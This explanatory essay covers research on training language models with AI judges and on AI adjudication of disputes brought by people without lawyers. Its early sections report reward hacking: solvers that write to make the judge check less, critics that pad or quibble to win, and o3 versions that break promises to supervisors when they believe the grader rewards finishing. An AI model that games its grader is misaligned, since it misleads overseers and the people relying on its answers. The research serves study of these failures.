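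They reran one of the three experiments with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the shortened stories, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. They did not repeat the tests on people, and accept that training for approval can create an incentive to mislead. The original result is therefore better evidence of what happens when a judge can't check the truth than of what ordinary training does.

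### A fixed judge and a stronger model

The evidence from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Zachary Kenton's team at Google DeepMind, is clearer because its judge had a fair chance of getting the verdict right. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and stayed unchanged during the training. The model being trained was slightly worse than the judge at first but soon overtook it. The researchers wanted to imitate a future in which an older model supervises the training of a stronger one.

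For each solution, the judge gave eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run.

When the model trained without an opponent, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model increasingly wrote text aimed at the judge instead of mathematics. One such habit appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Although nobody had altered the judge, its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, because the model had learned to write solutions that made the judge check less.

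To track the judge's agreement with the truth, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts and TN the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge that guesses scores about 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1. The table gives three invented examples, each with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

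| Invented judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Solver's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 72% | 0.61 |
| Exploited by the solver | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 92% | 0.29 |
| Exploited by a critic | 28 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 31% | 0.30 |

Between the first two rows, the reward rises by 20 points and the MCC falls by half, while the solver's accuracy stays at 70%. Someone who saw only the reward would think training was going well.

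The DeepMind team then added a critic, which read each solution and wrote a critique for the judge. They trained the same model as both solver and critic. If the solver's reward was 0.75, the critic's was 0.25. With the critic, the judge's MCC held up for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling.

The peak was also slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic recovered about 45% of the difference between training without a critic and training on true answers. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that the version with a critic had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. There were also only four runs with the critic, three without it and one with true answers.

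The steadier accuracy matters more than the two extra points. A developer with an answer key could stop the training at peak accuracy, but wouldn't need an AI judge. On a task such as open-ended research, a developer couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and would probably stop too early or too late. The figure of 72.6% therefore overstates how well training without a critic would work in practice.

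Another experiment in the same study may explain why persuasion tends to dominate. When the team used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. The model trained to satisfy the judge earned rewards on new problems that were much closer to those it earned on old ones. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skill depends more on the particular question. If so, a model can learn from a few problems how to persuade the judge on the rest.

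### The critic learns to win too

Training against an opponent can change which skills a model learns. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained some models to debate questions about a text and others to argue unopposed. During training, the debaters came to use more evidence from the text, while the unopposed models came to use less. By the end, most quotations in an unopposed model's second speech were repeats from its first. The debaters' skills also worked better on a judge that had not taken part in the training. Here, having an opponent seems to have favoured informative skill.

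The DeepMind experiment had a more mixed result. In most runs, the critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because confirming a solution earned it no reward. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped or failed to justify. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, and these occasionally won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

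In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team argues that a misleading critic is acceptable. Developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver, so what matters is whether the solver's answers improve. The team compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues a client's case regardless of guilt. That makes sense for training, but it would not reassure a party to a real dispute, who cares mainly about the verdict.

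The critic also exploited the judge. In preliminary runs without a limit on how much it could write, it wrote more and more and soon won on almost all the problems. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's post. The researchers blame the judge's bias towards long text, and they think players trained with debate will probably exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

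This is consistent with the fixed-answer experiments, in which padding had a modest effect and repetition hurt. Those experiments tested extra text that researchers had chosen, while training favors whatever extra text wins over the judge. A judge can give most long answers no advantage and still have a weakness that only a long answer can exploit.

As a safeguard, the team limited each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further a critique ran over. The solver's original solution had no such limit. Training stayed stable under all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, although the solver's accuracy held up.

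A word limit restricts informative skill as well as presentational skill. A critic can point out a wrong sign in 20 words, but it may need a page to show that a plausible theorem doesn't apply. Under a tight limit, it may do better by attacking something simple, and the judge may never hear about the serious flaw. The researchers acknowledge this drawback and found that finding the right limit takes some trial and error. They could see when accuracy collapsed because they had the true answers. Without an answer key, a developer would find it much harder to tell whether a limit was too loose or too strict.

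A critic that can identify correct solutions may still struggle to convince the judge. In a separate test, the team used true answers to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from or too hard to change.

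### Why a similar experiment looked worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, also on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the solver became more accurate, but that the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and that this exploitation got worse during training.

The DeepMind team's main explanation is that Wells and colleagues used easier problems. Their model could already solve most of them, and the judge was already accurate. The team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened the model by limiting how long it could reason.

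Easy problems could plausibly encourage misleading criticism. If a solver is right on 95 problems out of 100, a critic that exposes every real error wins only 5 times, and it can win more only by getting right answers rejected. If the solver is right on 70, the critic can win 30 times honestly. Elasky and colleagues also found that helpful critics had an advantage in spotting errors, but that advantage can add little when the judge is already accurate.

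However, the models, the training methods and the limits on the players also differed, and nobody has varied these one at a time. The two studies' findings are also more similar than their main results suggest, because the DeepMind critic also exploited its judge until the team restricted it. Carro and colleagues, who discuss both studies, still describe preventing such exploitation as an open challenge.

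A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because the judge may still accept right answers much more often than wrong ones. In the last row of the table of invented judges, a critic has persuaded the judge to reject most right answers, but the judge still accepts 40% of them and only 10% of wrong ones. In the row above, where the solver has exploited the judge, the judge accepts 97% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. The two judges have almost the same MCC, but being right raises the chance of acceptance by 30 points with the harsh judge and 17 with the exploited one. A model can therefore still learn to solve problems from a harsh judge, even though that judge would be terrible for anyone who needed a correct answer accepted.

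### Would a different judge help?

The DeepMind team tried several remedies besides the critic. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster. Making the solver set out its work in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and led to worse exploitation later. A critic that didn't train along with the solver was no better than having no critic, probably because the solver can learn to beat a critic that doesn't adapt, just as it learns to beat a fixed judge.

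Developers could also use several judges, assuming that a trick that works on one will fail on another. Zhou (2026) tested this on school-level maths problems in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A small Qwen3 model wrote answers, judged them itself and trained on its own verdicts. Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without working through the problem. During training, the share of answers the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

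The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges not used in the training. A Llama model accepted 48% of them before training and 57% afterwards, and a Gemma model went from accepting 76% to 92%. A panel of three models from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, went from accepting 44% to 55%. The wrong answers accepted after training were shorter on average than those accepted before, so longer answers don't explain the increase.

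Zhou shows that the room for this kind of exploitation depends on how often the model is wrong:

approval rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

The gap can't be larger than 1 − accuracy. When the model could reason before answering and started with 84% accuracy, the gap after training was only about 9 points. A model therefore has the most opportunity to fool its judge on tasks where its accuracy is low, which are also the tasks where it most needs good feedback.

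Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. Using this judge during training also prevented the problem from developing. But the judge in this test could solve about 93% of the questions when it was allowed to reason. This method is only as reliable as the judge's own solutions, so it helps much less when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. It also needs answers that the judge can compare exactly, which most legal disputes and research proposals don't have.

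Letting the judge reason may help on such tasks. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with judges that didn't reason earned higher and higher scores from those judges, but their scores from a separate "gold-standard" judge started to fall. Models trained with reasoning judges scored well with the gold-standard judge. This is encouraging, but the gold-standard scores still came from a judge rather than an answer key, and Zhou's results show that different judges can make the same mistakes.

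### From one judge's weaknesses to any grader's wishes

Training could also teach a model more generally to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run. By "grader" they mean the automated process that scores a model's work, which need not be an AI judge.

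They gave two copies of each version opposite beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

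| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader's supposed wishes much more closely, including when those wishes favoured honesty. The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of programming style, averaged over 14 tests. As training continued, the models sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to anything they read in the documents.

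Training that rewards cheating seems to make models adjust their behaviour more to what they believe about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass programming tests by altering them. On one choice of style, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. The shift also grew for Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

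The o3 results come from a single training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves. The tasks were mostly short programming exercises, and the invented documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. The findings also concern how the models respond to beliefs about a grader, not how well they can persuade one.

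If the tendency is general, though, replacing a judge that a model has learned to exploit may help only temporarily. The old tricks might fail on the new judge, but a model that has learned to look for what its grader rewards could adjust.

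## Would a person without a lawyer do better or worse before an AI judge?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, in which an AI judge decides the same dispute twice, once from a lawyer's account and once from the litigant's own. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, say that no study has measured, across several areas of law, how AI models perform on text that imitates the faults of lay writing. The indirect evidence suggests that an AI judge would reduce the harm from clumsy prose and unfamiliar procedure, but not from missing facts, unless it were designed to ask for them.

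### What goes wrong in a lay submission

In *Tighten, Cull and Focus* (2022), laypeople and lawyers explained the same legal problem to a mock online court, and retired judges rated some of the claims without knowing who had written them. The laypeople's claims were worse overall. Laypeople were less likely to report the legally important details, and when they did, they sometimes confused the reader about why a detail mattered. But some laypeople wrote very good claims, and some lawyers wrote claims too complicated to be worth the cost of pursuing.

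*LexPilot* (2026) measured how many important details people leave out when they describe a case. Sixteen undergraduates, half of them law students, read the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes per case, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts had marked as important, and the other students included 68.1%. The other students also wrote about 10% less, but if they had written as much as the law students, with the same number of details per word as before, they would have included only about 75%.

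Gaps like these compound, because a claim usually fails if any required element is missing. Suppose a claim needs three facts and a writer's chances of including each are independent. At the rates above, a law student would include all three about 65% of the time and a layperson about 32% of the time. But the study was small, and its participants were remembering somebody else's dispute. Real litigants know their own story far better, though they may not know which parts matter.

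Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks hide this problem because the benchmark questions present only the relevant facts, in order. A lawyer would normally do that sorting, so high scores show what a model can do for a lawyer, not for a pro se litigant. Lou and Shin cite a survey of US federal court clerks and chief judges, which found that pro se filings often were hard to read, omitted important information, or buried it in a long narrative.

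To show how one might test models on such material, Lou and Shin took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from law school exams, and made them messier. In one version, they put a typing error in every second, third or fourth word. In another, they added 10 or 30 sentences describing beautiful scenery on either side of each question, or scattered such sentences through it. Three small OpenAI models generally answered fewer questions correctly after these changes, and their ranking changed.

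This is a demonstration of a method more than a finding about AI judges, and Lou and Shin present it that way. A difference of a few points on 100 questions may be noise, few real letters have a mistake in every second word, and stronger models might do much better. The models were also answering exam questions, not deciding between two parties. On the other hand, scenery is easy to ignore, and Lou and Shin expect more damage from facts that sound relevant but aren't, such as a tenant's long account of the landlord's rudeness.

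They discuss omissions and mistaken legal assumptions but tested neither. For omissions, they cite research by Yang and colleagues in which models silently assumed missing details and answered 41.1% of the time. An AI judge that did this could assume a fact in favour of either party, and the other party wouldn't know there was anything to contest. Courts handle such gaps with the burden of proof, which determines who loses if a fact remains unproved. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) warn that an AI system that decides on weak evidence without correctly applying the burden of proof would bypass a fundamental part of fair procedure.

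A mistaken assumption about the law can also keep a person without a lawyer from making a better argument. Suppose the tenant with the burnt worktop believes that a landlord can never keep a deposit without a court order, and argues nothing else. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found that the models of the time often gave plausible answers to legal questions with false premises, so an early chatbot might have encouraged this tenant. In a dispute, the landlord's lawyer would soon correct the mistake, but would have no reason to mention that the move-in inventory gives the tenant a much better argument.

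The way people write can also count against them by revealing their background. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, asked language models to judge hypothetical defendants from a short text attributed to each. When the text was in African American English, the models more often convicted and more often chose the death penalty over life imprisonment. These were older models and had no other evidence, so the effect might be smaller with a full case file. People writing in a second language may face a similar risk, but the experiment doesn't show that.

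### Would strict rule-following help?

An AI judge might make up for some of the disadvantage of having no lawyer if it applied the law more faithfully than a human judge does. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court's decision followed precedent (earlier rulings on the same point). Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. Law students had responded in much the same way, but the judges had been swayed by sympathy and not by precedent.

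Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even told it to consider sympathy, but it still treated the sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025).

In another experiment, human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a 2026 lecture by Posner, reports that the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made none. However, "error" in the paper means any departure from the law, according to a passage quoted on Hacker News. Where the law sets a flexible standard, a judge who departs from its obvious reading may be using discretion the law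 allows.

Whether such formalism helps a sympathetic person with a badly argued case depends on what the law says and who has to find it. If the law is against them, they lose the chance that a human judge would have bent it in their favor. They should do better if the law is on their side and the judge already has the relevant rule, because they no longer need to seem deserving. An opposing lawyer would also gain nothing by portraying their client sympathetically, so that presentational skill would no longer be an advantage.

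The hardest case is a person who has the law on their side but doesn't know it. Lou and Shin cite research by O'Barr and Conley on small-claims courts, where people without lawyers told emotionally compelling stories that strayed from what the law required. A formalist judge gives no credit for such a story, so the person wins only if the judge finds the right rule without their help. Posner and Saran's experiment doesn't show how often that would happen, because it varied sympathy and precedent, not the quality of the arguments.

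The law also sometimes makes hardship relevant, for example by letting a judge delay an eviction for a sick tenant. A judge who ignored the illness would be misapplying the rule. Posner himself treats strict rule-following as a possible weakness, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. Rule-following also does not protect a party from a better advocate when the rule is unclear. Leading models still favoured the stronger advocate in the divided appeals that Suttle and Lillis used.

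### An AI arbitrator that works from documents

The American Arbitration Association opened an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls it the first AI tool that a major arbitration institution has used to generate awards. The Association's *AI Arbitrator* page now lists commercial disputes as well. According to the Association's *Faster. Better. Smarter*, self-represented parties and smaller companies account for nearly 40% of its commercial and construction cases, which means many potential users have little legal help.

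The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) require both parties to agree to use the system. If the respondent refuses, the claimant gets back the $2,500 filing cost. The dispute then goes to ordinary arbitration if the parties had already agreed to arbitrate with the Association.

If both parties agree, the claimant has 10 business days to submit a written statement, evidence and legal authority. The respondent has 10 days to answer, and the claimant has another 10 to reply. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties check the summaries. It also picks a human arbitrator from the Association's list, analyses the main issues and drafts an award with brief reasons.

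The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The parties see neither the draft nor the AI's analysis of the issues. After the award, they can ask the arbitrator to correct clerical errors and miscalculations but not to reconsider the decision.

The main results the Association advertises are cost savings of 35–45% and decisions that come 20–25% faster. These figures don't show whether the awards are right or how unrepresented parties fare. Slides by Didia (2026), in *Practical Exposure to AI*, describe tests against completed cases before the launch, with "human parity" as the benchmark. If past arbitrators preferred well-written submissions, a system that matched their awards could pass such a test and would reproduce the preference.

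The human arbitrator is the main safeguard against this, but only if the review is more than a formality. Travers Smith, another law firm, suggests that parties would want to know whether the human review confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. Courts may also examine how much an arbitrator relied on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI.

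The lack of a hearing is the greatest difficulty for a party who writes poorly. In a courtroom, the tenant might mention the inventory in passing, and an alert judge could ask to see it. Under the Association's rules, the AI and the human arbitrator consider only what the parties put in their submissions. Even a document that a party uploaded when the case began doesn't count unless the party selects it again. If a respondent submits nothing, the case goes ahead and the respondent can still lose.

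By checking the summaries, the party can catch a misreading before it affects the award. But if their letter left something out, an accurate summary will leave it out too. The parties can also comment on a summary of the key issues, which might alert someone to a point they had overlooked. By then it may be too late to add evidence, because the rules limit the decision to what the submissions contain.

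Working from documents also has advantages for people without lawyers. They don't have to speak in public, face a hostile lawyer or take a day off work, and they have two weeks to find somebody to read their draft. A nervous but well-organised person could do better than in court, while someone who explains things well only in conversation would probably do worse. Both effects would also occur with a human arbitrator who worked only from documents.

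### Which advantages would survive?

The table lists six advantages that lawyers and experienced parties have in court, and how each would probably change if an AI replaced the human judge. Most of these changes are inferred, because the measurements come from human courts or from experiments without real litigants.

| Source of advantage | Likely effect | What researchers have measured | What is inferred |
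|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting procedural rules | Shrinks | In human courts, lawyers help more where procedure is more complex | Software can guide people through filing |
| Finding evidence | Stays | Laypeople leave out more key details | An AI judge can't consider a document nobody submits |
| Knowing the officials | Changes form | Human judges report trusting government lawyers more | Frequent users learn how the system decides |
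| Choosing which cases to fight | Stays or grows | Governments appeal selectively | Simulated rulings make it easier to choose |
| Identifying the right legal point | Shrinks somewhat | Better points help advocates before AI judges | An AI judge may notice points nobody argued |
| Writing well | Shrinks for clear prose, may stay for persuasion | AI judges favour some advocates on identical facts | Standard summaries make submissions look more alike |

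If Sandefur is right that lawyers help mainly by knowing how to get a case through the system, a person without a lawyer has most to gain from simpler procedure. To start a case with the AI arbitrator, a claimant enters contact details, a brief overview of the dispute and the amount claimed, and attaches the arbitration agreement. The platform notifies the other side and sets the timetable. But a claimant who misses the deadline for submissions can still lose the case without a decision on its merits.

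Personal relationships with clerks and judges should matter less when software runs the case and picks the arbitrator. But the same AI handles every dispute, so a company that uses it 200 times can learn which arguments tend to work. Someone with only one case can't catch up by reading other people's awards, because the rules keep case materials confidential. Linna and Linna expect large law firms to have a similar advantage over smaller ones. Every firm can use the same leading models, but large firms can also give the models private records of past cases, which are especially valuable in arbitration because there is no public collection.

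The American Arbitration Association has also announced a Resolution Simulator, which runs on the AI arbitrator. The Association's *AI Arbitration Explained* describes it as a way for parties to find the strengths and weaknesses of their case before they start. This could save a one-shotter from spending $2,500 on a hopeless claim. A repeat player could use it on every dispute, settle the ones it expects to lose and improve its drafts in the rest. If the simulator were cheap enough to run many times on one case, a party could try different wordings, much as a model does in training.

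An AI judge might supply the right legal point itself, since it has read far more law than any tenant and doesn't have 50 other cases to hear that morning. The experiments so far suggest it wouldn't always. In the tests by Suttle and Lillis, reading the real lawyers' arguments helped the advocates, which shouldn't have happened if the judges had already thought of every good point. Those judges also started with a clear statement of the facts and the legal issue, which is what people without lawyers find hardest to prepare.

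Clumsy writing should matter less to an AI judge, which doesn't get tired or irritated. The AI arbitrator also summarizes both sides' submissions in the same format, so the human arbitrator may not notice the difference between a law firm's brief and an angry email. But the summaries may still carry over a persuasive framing of the dispute. Researchers could test the effect of writing quality by running a polished and a clumsy version of the same submission through the system, with identical facts and arguments, and comparing the draft awards.

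### Help from the judge

Courts already help people without lawyers in several ways. In *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), a prisoner had sued without a lawyer over his time in solitary confinement, and the lower courts had dismissed the case. The US Supreme Court revived it, holding the complaint to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers". Such lenient reading can save a badly written claim from early dismissal, but it can't add facts that the writer left out.

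The effect of reading pro se filings leniently is hard to measure because every federal court does it, which leaves no comparison group. It clearly hasn't made up for the lack of a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that judges still dismiss most of the pro se cases that end quickly. *The New Pro Se* (2026) notes that researchers have long distinguished getting into the legal system from getting a remedy out of it, and lenient reading helps mainly with getting in.

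Judges can also ask questions. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), a South Carolina court had jailed a father over unpaid child support without finding out whether he could afford to pay. The Supreme Court held that the state didn't have to give him a lawyer, at least when the mother had none either, if it provided other safeguards. It suggested telling the parent that ability to pay was the critical question, using a form to collect financial information, letting the parent answer questions about it at the hearing, and making an explicit finding. With these steps, the court would do much of what a lawyer does first, identifying the decisive fact and asking the client about it.

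The evidence that a judge's help changes outcomes is mixed. In Manhattan, the offer of a lawyer by lottery helped tenants even in front of judges known for guiding people without one, so a helpful judge isn't a full substitute for a lawyer. But the Harvard clinic's offer of legal help made no clear difference, and one possible reason is that the hearings were accessible to people without lawyers.

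Simpler court forms are an obvious remedy, but evidence that a form is difficult doesn't show that an easier one would change who wins. Slaw's *What Makes Court Forms Complex* (2019) describes a study of how difficult people found Canadian ones. The participants had no real dispute at stake, and the researchers did not assess the accuracy of their answers.

An AI adjudicator could easily do all of this. Developers could tell it to read clumsy submissions generously, and check whether it does by giving it the same submission rewritten in different styles. A form could adapt to each answer, so that a tenant who mentions a burn on the worktop is asked about the worktop's condition when they moved in. Human judges in busy courts lack the time for active questioning, but a model can ask 20 follow-up questions in every case. The published rules of the AI arbitrator don't include a stage for such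 questions.

Some tools already do this for one side. LawNext's *Courtroom5 Launches the Law Accelerator* (2026) describes a service that turns a person's story into the legal elements of a claim or defence, suggests which might apply, and flags any element without supporting facts. This addresses the omissions that *LexPilot* measured. It doesn't raise a neutrality problem because the service doesn't decide the case.

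A judge who does the same thing is in a more awkward position. In *Pliler v. Ford* (2004), the Supreme Court said that federal judges have no obligation to act as counsel or paralegal to litigants without lawyers, because doing so would undermine their role as impartial decision-makers. If a judge asks whether the landlord gave written notice, the question may give the tenant a defence they had never thought of. The landlord, who paid for a lawyer, can fairly complain that the judge deciding the case is helping the other side.

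A judge can follow a neutral rule, such as asking both parties for their evidence on every element of every claim. This would still help the less prepared party more, but so does any procedure that brings out the truth. Whether that help is unfair depends on the judge's purpose. If the aim is to reach the correct result on the facts and the law, asking a question that uncovers a valid defence is part of the job. If the parties are entitled to control their own cases and live with their choices, the judge should ask them to clarify what they have said without suggesting new claims.

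Even on the more generous view, it matters who asks the questions. A model that helped one party develop an argument might then find that argument more convincing, because it would be partly judging its own work. People can also learn from the questions what to say. A tenant who learns that the case depends on whether notice arrived may become more certain that it didn't.

Dividing the work between two AI systems would reduce these risks. One could question both parties and record its questions. After each side had replied to the other, the second could decide the case from their answers and documents. This is easier to arrange with AI than with people, because a court can seldom afford two judges for a dispute about a deposit. But if both systems used the same model, they might overlook the same things.

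### The same drafting help for both sides

Neutrality would be less of a problem if a court or arbitrator offered both parties the same AI assistant before the case reached a judge. Whether this made them more equal would depend on who gained more from it. Suppose two parties have equally good cases, but one has a lawyer with a skill of 2 and the other represents himself with a skill of 0.5. In the illustrative formula from the first section, with b = 1, the party with the lawyer wins 82% of the time.

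If the assistant adds 1 to each side's skill, nothing changes. If it raises anyone below 1.5 to that level and doesn't help the lawyer, the lawyer's side wins only 62% of the time. If skilled people use it better, so that it multiplies each side's skill by 1.5, the lawyer's side wins 90% of the time.

AI may help people without lawyers write better submissions. According to Legal Cheek, England's Lady Chief Justice told a parliamentary committee that many judges find AI-assisted submissions from people without lawyers shorter and easier to digest than unaided ones. This is only an impression, and a submission can be easier to read without being more likely to win.

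Lou and Shin fear the opposite. They argue that better models will help lawyers most because lawyers know which facts to enter and can recognise a wrong answer. A litigant without a lawyer who enters a mistaken theory may get back a confident version of it, perhaps supported by invented cases. They also cite research by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer when they lacked the information. If that persists, models could improve at law exams while becoming less reliable for people who leave out important information.

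In the closest thing to a direct test, Suttle and Lillis gave a summary to both strong and weak AI advocates, which narrowed the gaps between them only slightly, if at all. The advocates could all already write fluently and had the same facts, so the test can't show how much an assistant would help someone who lacked either advantage.

An assistant that only drafts would mostly help with the writing, but one that interviews both parties might also prompt the tenant to remember the inventory. Even then, the tenant may have thrown their copy away when they moved out, while the landlord's agent has every inventory on file. The assistant could suggest asking the landlord for a copy, but the tenant would need a procedure that made the landlord hand it over.
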